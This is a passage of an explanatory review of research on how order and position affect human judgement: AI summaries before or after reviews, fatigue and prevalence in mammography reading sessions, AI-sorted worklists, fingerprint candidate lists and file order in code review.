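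The researchers took real summaries from Amazon and edited each one to make a positive and a negative version. Each participant saw all four combinations of positive and negative summaries and reviews, so the two sources conflicted for half of the products.

The table shows how far a summary moved people's product ratings in the summary's direction. The figures are calculated from the coefficients of the study's statistical model, for someone whose earlier rating was average.

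| | Summary before reviews | Summary after reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Positive summary | 0.30 points | 0.16 points |
| Negative summary | 1.48 points | 0.62 points |
| Average | 0.89 points | 0.39 points |

Putting the summary first therefore more than doubled its average influence, adding 0.50 points on the five-point scale. Its influence on the likelihood of buying rose by 0.44 points. Both differences were significant (p < 0.001). Most of the effect came from negative summaries, possibly because the seller's description had already given people a good opinion of the product, which a positive summary could improve only a little.

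The reviews had about the same influence in either position, which is roughly what the belief-adjustment model predicts. In the pneumonia example, a piece of evidence changes the belief by 20 points when it comes first. When it comes second, the change is 28 points if it conflicts with the first piece and 12 if it agrees, which also averages 20. The AI summaries had much less influence when they came second, so people seem to have discounted them after reading the reviews. This could be sensible, because a summary of reviews offers little new information to someone who has just read some of them.

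For the same reason, the size of the effect may not carry over to diagnosis, where an AI can notice something that the physician missed. The products also had no correct rating, so the study can't show whether people who followed the summary made a mistake. Wang and colleagues measured the change immediately after each source, which doesn't show how much the final ratings depended on order.

The closest professional equivalent is a person who checks an AI summary against the documents it is based on, such as a physician with a summary of a patient's records. The shopping results suggest that a misleading summary will influence her more if she reads it first, but that reading the records can still change her mind. Everyone in the experiment had to look at both sources, whereas a physician with ten minutes per patient might stop after the summary.

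She might also not realise how much the summary had influenced her. Participants in the shopping study ranked the AI summary as more helpful than the reviews for about 16% of the products they judged, but it moved their ratings more than the reviews did for about 28%. A hospital that asks its physicians how much they rely on AI summaries could therefore underestimate their reliance.

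## The order of cases in a reading session

A reviewer may judge the hundredth case in a queue differently from the first, because she is tired, has settled into the task or is influenced by what she has just seen. Most of the evidence comes from breast screening, where readers read long lists of mammograms, mostly from healthy women. Few of the studies involved AI, but the findings are relevant to AI review because software can now sort the list. The readers had heavy workloads, but hardly any of the studies varied the time available.

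### Two readers in opposite orders

In English breast screening, two readers examine each woman's mammograms, and they normally go through a batch in the same order. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2014), a trial protocol, describes the work as pressurised and repetitive, with readers assessing about two women's mammograms a minute. The researchers suspected a vigilance decrement, in which people miss more targets the longer they search. Because both readers normally follow the same order, a decrement would affect both readings of the mammograms at the end of a batch.

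The proposed remedy was for one reader to read the batch in reverse order. Suppose each reader misses 10% of the cancers in the first half of her reading and 30% in the second half, and one reader's misses don't depend on the other's. If they read in the same order, the share of cancers that both miss is 1% in the first half of the batch (0.1 × 0.1) and 9% in the second (0.3 × 0.3), an average of 5%. If they read in opposite orders, every woman gets one fresh reader and one tired one, and that share is 3% throughout the batch (0.1 × 0.3).

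*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports results for 1,194,147 women at 46 screening centres. The 360 readers worked through 37,688 batches with a median of 35 women each. Software randomly assigned each batch to one of four arrangements: both readers forwards, both backwards, only the first backwards, or only the second backwards. Because both readers sometimes went backwards, a reader going backwards couldn't tell which group the batch was in.

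| | Same order | Opposite orders | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer detected | 0.87% | 0.88% | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) |
| Women recalled | 4.17% | 4.14% | −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.04) |
| Women on whom the readers disagreed | 3.48% | 3.43% | −0.05 (−0.11 to 0.02) |

The researchers had hoped to find one extra cancer per 2,000 women, an increase of 0.05 percentage points, which is just outside the interval. The disagreement rate didn't rise, although opposite orders should have raised it by letting a fresh reader catch what a tired one had missed.

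The trial may have underestimated the benefit of opposite orders, because only 16 of the centres had systems designed to hide the first reader's decision from the second. A second reader who looks up that decision is not giving an independent opinion, whatever order she reads the cases in.

Even with fully independent readers, this design can only detect a large decline. In the example, the benefit of opposite orders is half the square of the gap between the two miss rates, which is 0.2² / 2, or 2 percentage points. If readers missed 18% of cancers early and 22% later, the benefit would be 0.04² / 2, or 0.08 points, which is less than one extra cancer found per 1,000 cancers. The trial therefore shows that reversing the order isn't worthwhile, but it doesn't show that readers stay equally good throughout a session.

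### Two hundred examinations without a break

To find out whether they do, researchers have to compare the same readers' results early and late in a session. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison with the trial's records on 1,069,566 women and all 360 readers. Readers often went through several batches in a row, so the researchers counted how many examinations each had done since her last break, up to 200. They defined a break as at least 20 minutes without entering a decision.

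Readers became faster and recalled fewer women as the session went on. The average time per examination fell from 73.7 seconds at the start to 60.6 at the 100th examination and 55.1 at the 200th. The recall rate at the same points fell from 4.66% to 3.69% and then 3.24%.

Cancer detection didn't fall significantly. The odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 with every five extra examinations (95% interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Between the 10th and the 200th examination, this compounds to about 7% fewer cancers detected, with an interval from 20% fewer to 3% more, so the data are consistent with either no decline or a modest one.

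Both readers became faster and recalled fewer women as they went along, even though in half of the batches they examined the same women in opposite orders. The change must therefore come from the reader's position in the session, not from differences between the women at the start and end of a list. The researchers also checked whether readers who chose long sessions were simply faster and less inclined to recall, and found the same pattern when they compared only sessions above a given length.

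A break partly reverses the change. The recall rate was about 5% at the start of a session following at least eight hours away from reading, and 4.7% after any break of 20 minutes or more.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that accuracy improves during a session, and recommend letting readers do up to 200 examinations in a row and choose their own breaks. They calculate that a programme screening 2 million women a year would recall 28,400 more at the recall rate for the start of a session than at the rate for the 200th examination. No programme could avoid all of these recalls, because every session includes early examinations.

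Readers can also achieve this improvement without getting better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. Their measured ability to do this showed no clear change, while their cut-off for saying "yes" rose. A reader who calls back many women with only faint signs of cancer can raise her cut-off and avoid many false alarms while missing few additional cancers.

### A small decline in Norway

*Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021), a Norwegian study with more readings, did find a decline in detection. It analysed 2,937,312 readings by 148 radiologists and treated 15 minutes without a decision as a break. In Norway, radiologists discuss each positive reading and then decide whether to recall the woman.

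| Position since the last break | Cancers called positive, per 1,000 readings | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 7.2 | 93.2% | 93.4% |
| 4–16 | 4.3 | 88.8% | 95.1% |
| 17–33 | 4.0 | 87.8% | 95.6% |
| 34–66 | 3.9 | 86.2% | 95.9% |
| 67 and above | 3.8 | 83.7% | 96.5% |

The first row is so different because some radiologists apparently knew which examinations looked suspicious and read them first. Backmann and colleagues therefore left out the first three positions when they modelled the trend, and adjusted for the time of day and the day of the week. In their model, cancers called positive fell from 4.0 per 1,000 readings at the 10th position to 3.6 at the 200th, and false positives fell from 5.4% to 3.9%. For every 1,000 readings, radiologists would therefore send about 15 fewer healthy women for discussion at the 200th position than at the 10th, but would find 0.4 fewer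 cancers.

The English and Norwegian studies often reach different conclusions, but their estimates are close. Over the same stretch, the best English estimate was a 7% drop, which was not statistically significant, and the Norwegian estimate was a 10% drop. Both studies also found that readers sped up and gave fewer false alarms. The simplest explanation for both results is that readers become less willing to call a case positive during a session, and so miss slightly more cancers.

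Neither study counted missed cancers perfectly. The Norwegian study counted a miss only if the other radiologist had called the examination positive, so it left out cancers that both overlooked, and the true sensitivity is lower than reported. The English study also included 2,046 cancers found through symptoms within three years of screening, but some of these were probably not visible on the mammogram, and the records may be incomplete.

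In the Norwegian data, the median reading time fell from 35 seconds at the 10th position to 23 at the 150th, but Backmann and colleagues estimate that faster reading accounted for only 17% of the effect of position on finding cancers. The rest of the decline could come from fatigue or from readers' falling expectation of finding anything.

### A fast change in American screening

Some of the change happens too quickly to be fatigue. *Changes in Reader Performance During Sequential Reading* (Abbey, Bandos and colleagues, 2024) examined 121,652 screening examinations read by 15 radiologists. The examinations used tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that images the breast in thin slices and takes longer to read than standard mammography. The false positive rate was 15.5% for the first examination in a batch and 10.5% after three, while sensitivity barely changed (82.6% and 84.2%).

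Adjusting for the women's age and breast density, the time of day and other factors reduced the drop to about two points, from 11.5% to 9.4%. More than half of the original five-point drop therefore came from differences between the examinations or in when the radiologists read them. The remaining drop appeared within three examinations, which took less than ten minutes at an average of about three minutes each. That is too soon after a break for fatigue to explain it, so the radiologists were probably adjusting to the task.

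### Why test sets may show larger changes

The decline can look much worse in experiments than in routine screening. In *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014) reanalysed six reader studies, combining two of them. Each study used a test set in which at least 40% of cases were abnormal. The table gives the estimated change from the beginning to the end of a session, with asterisks marking statistically significant changes.

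| Test set | Sensitivity, percentage points | Specificity, percentage points | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 mammograms | +15* | +8* | −16%* |
| 50 mammograms | −7 | +7 | −23%* |
| 60 bone X-rays | −1 | +27* | −18%* |
| 100 chest X-rays | −8* | +5 | not recorded |
| 100 chest CT scans | −41* | +3 | −9%* |

Readers sped up in every study that recorded time, as they do in real screening. But changes in accuracy were large and inconsistent, ranging from a 15-point gain in sensitivity to a 41-point loss.

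The CT study is the most relevant to time pressure, because the scans scrolled past at a fixed speed and the readers couldn't slow down for a difficult one. It also had one of the longest sessions and the most images per case, so the fixed speed may not have caused the large fall in sensitivity. The order of cases is another possible cause, because most of the studies used only a few orders. If harder nodules happened to come late in those, sensitivity would have fallen even if the readers weren't tired.

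The English and Norwegian results suggest that these changes are smaller in real screening than in experiments, even though cancer is much rarer in real screening and sessions can be longer. This is evidence against rare targets or fatigue as the main cause. Readers in an experiment may be getting used to the test. For example, a radiologist who expects one cancer in 150 women has to adjust when half of the cases are abnormal. She also knows that a cancer she misses in the experiment will harm nobody, and she may have to finish the set when she would normally have taken a break.

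Control over pace may be especially important. The vigilance decrement first attracted attention in the Second World War, when radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. A signal on a radar screen soon disappears, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader has finished with it. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2024) describe a study of 22 airport baggage screeners that supports this explanation. The screeners' performance declined over time when bags arrived at a high rate, but showed little sign of declining at a low or medium rate. This is some of the only direct evidence that time pressure changes the effect of a case's position.

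Readers who choose their own pace may still do worse in very long sittings. In *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)*, Jones, Marshall and colleagues (2024) had 43 mammogram readers assess 125 breast MRI scans in batches of any size they chose. Their accuracy tended to worsen in batches of more than 50. However, the readers who read large batches may have been more hurried, and all of them were still learning to read this kind of scan.

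### Sorting mammograms by breast density

How a radiologist reads a case could depend on the case just before it, as well as on its position in the session. A hospital can change which cases follow each other by sorting the list. In *Enhancing Radiologist Reading Performance by Ordering Screening Mammograms* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2024), 13 Dutch radiologists read the same 150 mammograms in three orders. One was random. Another went from lowest to highest breast density, as measured by software. (Dense breasts contain more glandular and fibrous tissue, which looks white on a mammogram and can hide a tumour.) For the third, a machine-learning model measured how similar the mammograms were and placed similar ones next to each other.

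The table combines the published results with the more precise AUCs that Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2024) gave in a conference poster.

| | Random | By increasing density | By machine-learned similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.921 | 0.934 | 0.92 |
| Sensitivity | 80.8% | 81.4% | 80.4% |
| Specificity | 85.8% | 89.3% | 84.1% |
| Seconds per examination | 27.9 | 24.3 | 28.4 |
| Eye fixations per examination | 52 | 47 | 54 |

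Sorting by density made the radiologists faster and slightly more accurate, and the improvements in reading time and AUC were statistically significant. The evidence that specificity improved is weaker. The p-value was 0.04 in the published paper, which the researchers did not count as evidence of a difference, presumably because they had made several comparisons. The 3.5-point gain in specificity corresponds to between two and three fewer false alarms per radiologist over 75 healthy women.

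The time saved is more impressive, since a radiologist who reads 270 examinations a day would save about 16 minutes at 3.6 seconds per examination. Sorting by similarity made the radiologists slightly but significantly slower than random order did.

### Visual adaptation

The researchers suggest that the cause is visual adaptation, in which the visual system adjusts its sensitivity based on what a person has been looking at. After a radiologist has viewed many dense mammograms, dense tissue becomes the expected background, and anything different may stand out more. In a random list, the background keeps changing and the radiologist has to readjust. Gommers cites earlier experiments in which non-radiologists found simulated targets faster in dense or fatty patches of mammogram after viewing other patches of the same type.

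The similarity order failed, which is a problem for the simplest version of this explanation, since adaptation should help whenever neighbouring images look alike. But the model may have grouped images by features that don't matter to human vision, in which case density could still be the right thing to sort by. The results are also consistent with other explanations, such as that radiologists do better when a list starts with easy cases and gradually gets harder.

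Gommers and colleagues suggest also testing the reverse order, from high density to low, which would help to separate the two explanations. Neighbouring mammograms are just as similar in either direction, so adaptation should help about equally in both. If radiologists benefit from starting with easy cases, the reverse order should remove the advantage.

The test set also limits how well the results apply to screening. Half of the women had cancer, and the radiologists gave false alarms on 14% of the healthy ones in random order. The Dutch programme recalls only 2.3% of all women screened. The radiologists were therefore using a much lower cut-off than usual, and a gain in specificity at that cut-off might shrink or disappear at their normal one. The researchers call for studies in ordinary screening, without added cancers.

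Researchers running such a study would need to examine readings at the end of the list closely. High breast density both raises a woman's risk of cancer and hides tumours, so this order places many of the most difficult cases last. The English and Norwegian results suggest that readers are least willing to say "yes" at that point. That shift may not occur in a session of 150 test cases, half of which show cancer.

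### The pull of the previous image

Adaptation tends to make a new image look more different from the previous ones, whereas serial dependence makes it look more similar. In *Serial dependence in the perceptual judgments of radiologists*, Manassi, Ghirardo and colleagues (2021) showed radiologists simulated lesions on real radiographs and asked them to reproduce each lesion's shape. On average, the shape they reported was pulled 13% of the way towards the lesion in the previous image. Untrained people showed a similar bias.

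Suppose lesion shapes run along a scale from 0 to 100, with the previous lesion at 60 and the current one at 40. A 13% pull toward the previous lesion would make the radiologist report 40 + (0.13 × 20), or about 43. This would rarely change a diagnosis, but it could if the lesion were close to the boundary between harmless and suspicious.

The experiment measured perceived shape, so it doesn't show that a cancer makes the next woman's mammogram look more cancerous. If cancers do have this effect, random order would spread the errors in both directions across the list. In a list sorted by suspicion, healthy women's mammograms near the top would look slightly more cancerous than they are, and mammograms with cancer near the bottom would look slightly less so.

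### Waiting times when AI sorts the queue

Hospitals usually sort cases by AI score to get urgent patients seen sooner, and this can work well. In *Advanced machine learning in action* (Arbabshirani, Fornwalt and colleagues, 2018), an AI checked 347 routine head CT scans for bleeding in the brain over three months and upgraded 94 of them to urgent. The median time to diagnosis was 19 minutes for the upgraded scans and 512 minutes for those that stayed routine.

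Radiologists reported bleeding in 60 of the 94 scans that the AI had moved up. A specialist later reviewed the other 34 and found four probable bleeds that the radiologists had overlooked. If all four were real, the radiologists missed 4 of 64 bleeds, or about 6%. Faster reading therefore doesn't guarantee correct reading, but the figures don't show whether moving the scans up made misses more or less likely.

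Sorting scans by AI score shortens the wait for some patients and lengthens it for others. If every scan takes equally long to read, the total waiting time stays the same. The longer waits are harmless for healthy patients, but the AI will sometimes give a sick patient a low score, which can delay the reading of their scan.

Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2021), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, simulated using AI to sort a hospital's chest X-rays by urgency. For patients with a collapsed lung, sorting cut the average time to a report from 80 minutes to 36. But the longest time rose from about 15 hours to almost 22, because patients whom the AI had wrongly classed as normal went to the back of the queue. Limiting how long any X-ray could wait reduced the problem.

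### The end of a sorted queue

A sick patient at the back of the queue may face a second danger, which is that the radiologist no longer expects to find anything. Suppose 1,000 women have screening mammograms and eight have cancer. In random order, any 100 examinations contain 0.8 cancers on average. An AI that is good but imperfect might sort them like this:

| Place in the sorted queue | Examinations | Cancers | Prevalence |
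|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 6 | 6% |
| Next | 200 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Last | 700 | 1 | 0.14% |

If our radiologist reads 100 examinations per sitting, she sees six cancers in the first sitting and one in the last seven combined, so prevalence is about 42 times as high in the first sitting as in the last seven. Since people miss more targets when targets are rare, she may become better at finding cancers near the top of the list and worse at finding those near the bottom.

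She doesn't necessarily miss more cancers in total. Suppose she would miss 30% of them in random order, or 2.4 of the eight. After sorting, she might miss 20% in the first group, 30% in the next and 50% in the last. The total would be 1.2 + 0.3 + 0.5, or 2.0 cancers, fewer than in random order. Even if she missed every cancer in the last group, the total would be only 2.5.

But the total is the wrong measure if her job is to catch the AI's mistakes. The cancer in the last group is there because the AI gave it a low score, so only she can still catch it. Sorting has her read the cancers the AI has already found when she is most alert, and leaves the ones it missed until she is least alert.

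Some of her reluctance at the end would be reasonable. Suppose she sees a spot that is 20 times as likely to appear in a woman with cancer as in a healthy one. In the first group, where 6 in 100 women have cancer, the spot raises the chance of cancer to 56%. In the last group, where 1 in 700 has it, the spot raises the chance to just under 3%. Only about one in five of the women recalled in CO-OPS had cancer, so a 3% chance is far below what usually justifies a recall. She makes a mistake only if she raises her cut-off too far or stops searching properly.

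No published study seems to have compared how many cancers radiologists miss at the end of an AI-sorted queue with how many of the same cancers they miss in random order. The MASAI trial gave radiologists separate lists for higher-risk and lower-risk women, but tested this together with several other changes.

The closest evidence comes from Norway, where readers tend to read suspicious examinations first, a mild form of manual sorting. By Backmann and colleagues' figures, there were 7.7 known cancers per 1,000 readings in the first three positions and 4.6 in the rest, compared with 4.9 overall. The rest of the batch therefore had only about 5% fewer cancers than it would have had in random order, compared with 82% fewer for the last group in the invented example. Backmann and colleagues suggest that having fewer cancers in the rest of the batch could have strengthened the prevalence effect,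 but they didn't measure how many misses this caused.

Measuring it directly would be difficult because the last group contains so few cancers. With one cancer in that group for every 1,000 women screened, researchers would need to screen 100,000 women to collect 100 such cancers, then wait several years for the missed ones to appear. A faster method would be to add known cancers to the normal workload, as Evans and colleagues did in a working clinic. Researchers could choose cancers that the AI had scored low, place them at the end of a sorted queue for some radiologists and at random positions for others, and compare how often each set of radiologists missed them.

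A deadline could make the end of the queue even riskier. The radiologist has less of her shift left when she gets there, and the English readers were already spending a quarter less time per examination by their 200th. She may also feel that the AI's sorting justifies hurrying. None of the studies of sorted queues varied time pressure, so the size of this risk is unknown.

If the risk proves serious, a screening programme could let radiologists read the low-scoring examinations first, straight after a break, when the English readers were most willing to recall. A delay of a few hours matters for few screening results. The programme could also mix some high-scoring examinations into the rest of the list. The 2014 review of test sets by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cites laboratory research in which short bursts of frequent targets cured the prevalence effect in searches for rare ones. In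 an emergency department, though, holding back high-scoring scans would delay results for the patients the sorting was meant to help.

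## Position in a list: fingerprint candidates and proposed code changes

A single case can also contain a list. When police find a fingerprint at a crime scene, software searches a database and gives an examiner a ranked list of similar prints. A programmer reviewing a colleague's changes gets a list of altered files. The examiner and the programmer may both look less carefully as they go down the list. Researchers have changed the positions of items in such lists, and some measured how long people took, but none of the studies below varied time pressure.

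### How a fingerprint search works

A print from a crime scene, which examiners call a latent mark, is often partial or smudged. An Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS) compares the mark with stored prints of known people and scores each one for similarity. In tests of such software by NIST, the US standards agency, each search listed the top 50 candidates, with the highest score at rank 1. For each candidate, an examiner decides whether the two prints came from the same finger (an identification), came from different fingers (an exclusion) or don't show enough to tell (inconclusive).

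Large databases make this harder because they contain more strangers' prints that happen to look like the mark. Suppose one stored print in a million is similar enough to fool an examiner. A database of 3,000 prints would contain 0.003 of these on average, and a database of 30 million would contain 30. The software would also put them near the top of the list because it ranks prints by similarity.

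### Moving the true match

Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, tested whether a candidate's position in a list affects how examiners judge it. The first of their three experiments, also published in the *Journal of Forensic Sciences* in 2012, involved 23 qualified examiners, who did the comparisons as part of their routine work and didn't know they were in a study.

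The researchers generated a list of 10 or 20 candidates for each of 160 marks of medium or low quality. They made five versions of each list. One had no matching print, and the others had the match at the top, near the top (second or third), low down (8th of 10 or 15th of 20) or at the bottom. Different examiners received different versions, so the researchers could compare judgements of the same pair of prints in different positions. Examiners had to judge every candidate, even after finding a match. The researchers timed them but set no time limit.

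About half of the lists contained the match. The reported percentages imply that it was first in half of those lists and second, third and fourth in a sixth each. The table shows how often examiners missed the match, by calling it an exclusion or inconclusive.

| Position of the match | Missed, 10 candidates | Missed, 20 candidates | Missed, all lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 25.8% | 26.6% | 26.2% |
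| Near the top | 30.9% | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| Low | 30.3% | 32.2% | 31.3% |
| Bottom | 23.7% | 28.9% | 26.3% |

Position had no significant effect on misses (p = 0.34). Examiners missed 26.2% of the matches at the top of the list and 28.6% of those lower down. If we treat the comparisons as independent, the 95% interval for this difference runs from about 2 percentage points fewer misses in the lower positions to 6 or 7 points more.

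Examiners spent significantly longer on the match when it was at the top of the list than when it was lower down. They also spent less time per candidate on the longer lists.

### Quick comparisons

Examiners who spent less time on a matching print were more likely to miss it, and Dror and Wertheim found that position mattered more in quick comparisons. Their statistical model gives a miss rate for each comparison time. They don't state the units, but the model fits the overall miss rate if time is in seconds and the logarithms are natural.

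| Time on the matching print | Predicted misses, match at the top | Predicted misses, match lower down |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 39% | 49% |
| 2 minutes | 30% | 30% |
| 5 minutes | 24% | 20% |

This suggests that a deadline could make examiners miss more of the matches that the software ranks low. But the examiners chose how long to spend, so a short comparison may be a result of missing the match instead of its cause. An examiner who sees no similarity may move on quickly, while one who notices some may spend several minutes checking. In *Characterizing missed identifications and errors in latent fingerprint comparisons using eye-tracking data*, Busey, Heise and colleagues (2021) studied 1,444 difficult comparisons by 121 examiners and also found that missed identifications were associated with shorter comparisons and fewer regions visited. Their study has the same problem, because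 they measured time but did not assign time limits, which researchers would have to do to find out what effect hurrying has.

The effect of position on comparison time also did not replicate. In Dror and Wertheim's third experiment, which used new prints and varied both positions and scores, the match's position had no significant effect on time (p = 0.30) or misses (p = 0.88). Their conclusions rely mainly on the first experiment.

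In the second experiment, examiners missed more matches when the researchers shuffled the prints so that rank and score no longer reflected similarity. The odds of a miss were about 1.5 times as high. But shuffling also roughly halved the average score shown beside the matching print, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a lower rank from that of a lower score.

### False identifications near the top

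A false identification can be more serious than a miss, because it can implicate an innocent person. Dror and Wertheim mention the Madrid train bombing case, in which a suspect was wrongly identified after a large database search turned up a remarkably similar print.

Examiners in the first experiment made 49 false identifications in 55,200 comparisons, mostly at the top of the list. In the 10-candidate lists, the odds of a false identification fell by about 35% with each place down the list. Position could explain this, but candidates near the top also looked more like the mark.

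Dror and Wertheim argue that similarity can't be the whole explanation, because some of these errors occurred in lists that also contained the true match lower down. An examiner choosing the most similar print should have chosen the match. But examiners failed to recognise more than a quarter of the matches, and when an examiner doesn't recognise the match, the most similar of the remaining prints is probably still near the top.

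Many of the 49 errors may also have been slips. In 37 of them, the examiner had identified more than one candidate on the same list, which can't be right. Other examiners suggested that the person had probably clicked the wrong button or clicked twice. Excluding these leaves only 12 errors. In the 20-candidate lists that contained the match, all four false identifications may have been slips. The evidence that position itself causes false identifications is therefore weak.

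### Why it makes sense to look harder at the top

If the software usually ranks the match first, an examiner with limited time should spend more of it on the first candidate. Suppose she has 20 minutes for each list of ten, and that out of 100 lists, 80 have the match in first place, 10 have it lower down and 10 don't have it at all. If she spends 2 minutes on every candidate, she misses 30% of the matches, or 27. If she spends 6.5 minutes on the first candidate and 1.5 minutes on each of the others, she misses 10% of the matches in first place and 40% of those lower down, or 12 in total.

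| | Equal time on all ten | 6.5 minutes on the first, 1.5 on each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Matches missed in first place | 24 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
| Matches missed lower down | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Total missed | 27 of 90 | 12 of 90 |

A fingerprint examiner who looks harder at the top of the candidate list avoids more than half of the misses she would otherwise make, but she misses more of the matches that the software ranked too low. The same problem occurs at the end of an AI-sorted queue.

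Her habit also makes the software look better than it is. The software ranked the match first in 80 of the 90 lists that contained one, or 89%. She finds 72 of those 80 matches but only 6 of the 10 lower down, so the figure in her laboratory's records is 72 of 78, or 92%. If she takes this as a reason to spend even less time on the lower candidates, the gap between the recorded and true rates will grow.

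A laboratory could remove the ranking by shuffling the list. Dror and Wertheim say this would be simple, but that researchers first need to check whether the ranking helps examiners more than it biases them. In the example, an examiner who can't see the ranking has to divide her time equally, and misses 27 matches instead of 12. Shuffling would make more sense if she had enough time to examine every candidate properly. Gibb and Riemen (2023) point out in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* that fingerprint systems have traditionally been search tools with little support for the rest of the examiner's workflow. They propose the Dutch national police's system, which includes measures against bias and error, as a benchmark.

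### Lists of faces

Face-recognition software produces similar lists, and people are bad at checking them. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* reports that people made errors on about half of the lists in a test with real passport photographs. Passport officers who checked an average of 60 lists a day at work did no better than untrained students. If their work is as hard as the test, they could be wrong on about 30 lists a day.

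A similarity score shown beside a face can influence how people judge it. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared one face with three candidates, none of whom was the same person. They saw the software's similarity scores in one task and background information, such as a criminal record, in another. They rated how similar each candidate looked and decided whether any of them was a match. Both kinds of information affected their decisions. The experiment did not vary the time available.

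Because every candidate was wrong, any identification was an error. The experiment shows how a score can mislead people, but not how often it would help them find the right person. Real scores are usually informative, so hiding them could prevent some errors but cause others.

Another option is to show the faces one at a time. *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, an Italian experiment with students, compares this with showing them all together. Research on eyewitnesses raises the concern that people who see all the faces together may assume one of them must be the culprit and choose the most similar. But showing the faces one at a time doesn't remove the effect of position, because one face still has to come first.

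### Linear sequential unmasking

Seeing a candidate can also change how an examiner reads the mark. If the candidate's print has a ridge that splits in two, she may think she sees the same split in a smudged part of the mark. She would then count the split as evidence of a match, although she noticed it only because of the candidate.

Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Letter to the Editor- Context Management Toolbox*, proposed a remedy called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner studies the mark and documents its features before seeing the candidate's print. She may revise her description of the mark afterwards, but only within limits, and she has to record each change.

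For example, an examiner might record nine features in the mark before seeing the candidate's print. After seeing it, she adds four more and finds all 13 in the print. Without the record, all 13 would look equally convincing to a colleague checking her work. With it, the colleague can see that she noticed four of them only after she knew what to look for, and may give those four less weight.

This resembles the two-step workflow in radiology, where the radiologist records a diagnosis and may then be reluctant to change it. But the examiner has not yet seen any candidate, so she can only commit to a description of the evidence and has no earlier answer about the match to defend.

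The 2015 version applies to comparisons, such as checking a mark against a suspect's print. In 2021, Dror and Kukucka published an expanded version for forensic decisions in general, including those that involve no comparison, such as a pathologist's decision about a cause of death. In this version, the examiner starts with the evidence alone and then receives other information in an order based on how relevant and objective it is and how strongly it could bias her. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025), a short guide from a US forensic statistics centre, includes a worksheet to help laboratories do this.

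Some practitioners object that much of the research on bias had untrained students examine complex evidence such as fingerprints. Dror and Wertheim's experiments avoid this problem, but they tested the effect of the list, not the remedy. Strict limits on revision could also cause an examiner to miss true matches, because a candidate's print can help her notice a real feature in a poor mark. Small laboratories may also lack a second person to hold information back until she needs it.

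There is little direct evidence that the procedure reduces errors. According to CSAFE, the worksheet's developers were still looking for laboratories to test it when they published it. *Context Effects in Forensic Entomology and Use of Sequential Unmasking in Casework* (Archer and Wallman, 2016) describes using sequential unmasking in real cases involving insect evidence, which suggests that it is practical but doesn't show whether it improves accuracy. A direct test would give the same marks to two groups of examiners, require only one group to document each mark first, and compare the groups' misses, false identifications and time.

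Even if the procedure works, it only partly solves the problem of a ranked list. It protects the examiner's description of the mark, but she still has to go through the candidates in some order. If she can see the ranking, she may give less time to those at the bottom.

### File order in code review

Programmers usually have a colleague check their changes before adding them to a shared project. The proposed set of changes is called a pull request, and tools such as GitHub list its files alphabetically. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) examined whether files near the end of the list get less attention.

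In 219,476 past pull requests from 138 Java projects, files near the start of the list received more comments. The odds of a file receiving any comment were about 29% lower at the end of the list than at the start, after adjusting for the number of changed lines, the number of commenters and whether the file was a test.

This analysis can't show that position was the cause. Alphabetical order depends on file names, and names are related to what the files do. For example, a folder called "core" always comes before one called "utils" and may contain more important code. The data also cover comments but not reading time, so reviewers might have read a file carefully without commenting on it.

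The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which 106 people, mostly software developers, reviewed a change to five files of similar length. The first file contained one bug and the last file contained another. For about half of the participants, the researchers renamed the files so that the first and last swapped places. Participants had no time limit, but the software logged how long each file was on the screen.

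One bug was in a discount rule. The documentation said customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get 10% off, but the code left out level 2. The other was a missing "break" statement in a list of countries, which caused the program to add an extra charge to UK orders.

| | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Discount bug | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
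| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |
| Both bugs combined | 60 of 106 (57%) | 42 of 106 (40%) |

The difference was significant for the discount bug (p = 0.011) but not for the missing "break" (p = 0.35). Fregnan and colleagues report that the odds of finding the discount bug were 64% lower when it was in the last file. The odds fell from 1.55 (34 reviewers found it and 22 missed it) to 0.56 (18 found it and 32 missed it). The detection rate fell by less, from 61% to 36%, a drop of about two-fifths.

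Fregnan and colleagues suggest that position matters more for bugs that take more mental effort to find. A reviewer has to compare the code with the documentation to find the discount bug, but she can spot a missing "break" without fully understanding the code because it is a familiar pattern. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The effect of position was 16 percentage points larger for the discount bug, with a 95% interval from about −11 to 42, so position could have mattered equally for both bugs.

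Participants kept the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. They may have been tired by the end, or may have spent extra time on the first file working out what the change was for. When asked about the discount bug, 73% said its position had not influenced whether they found it.

### Bugs that appear later

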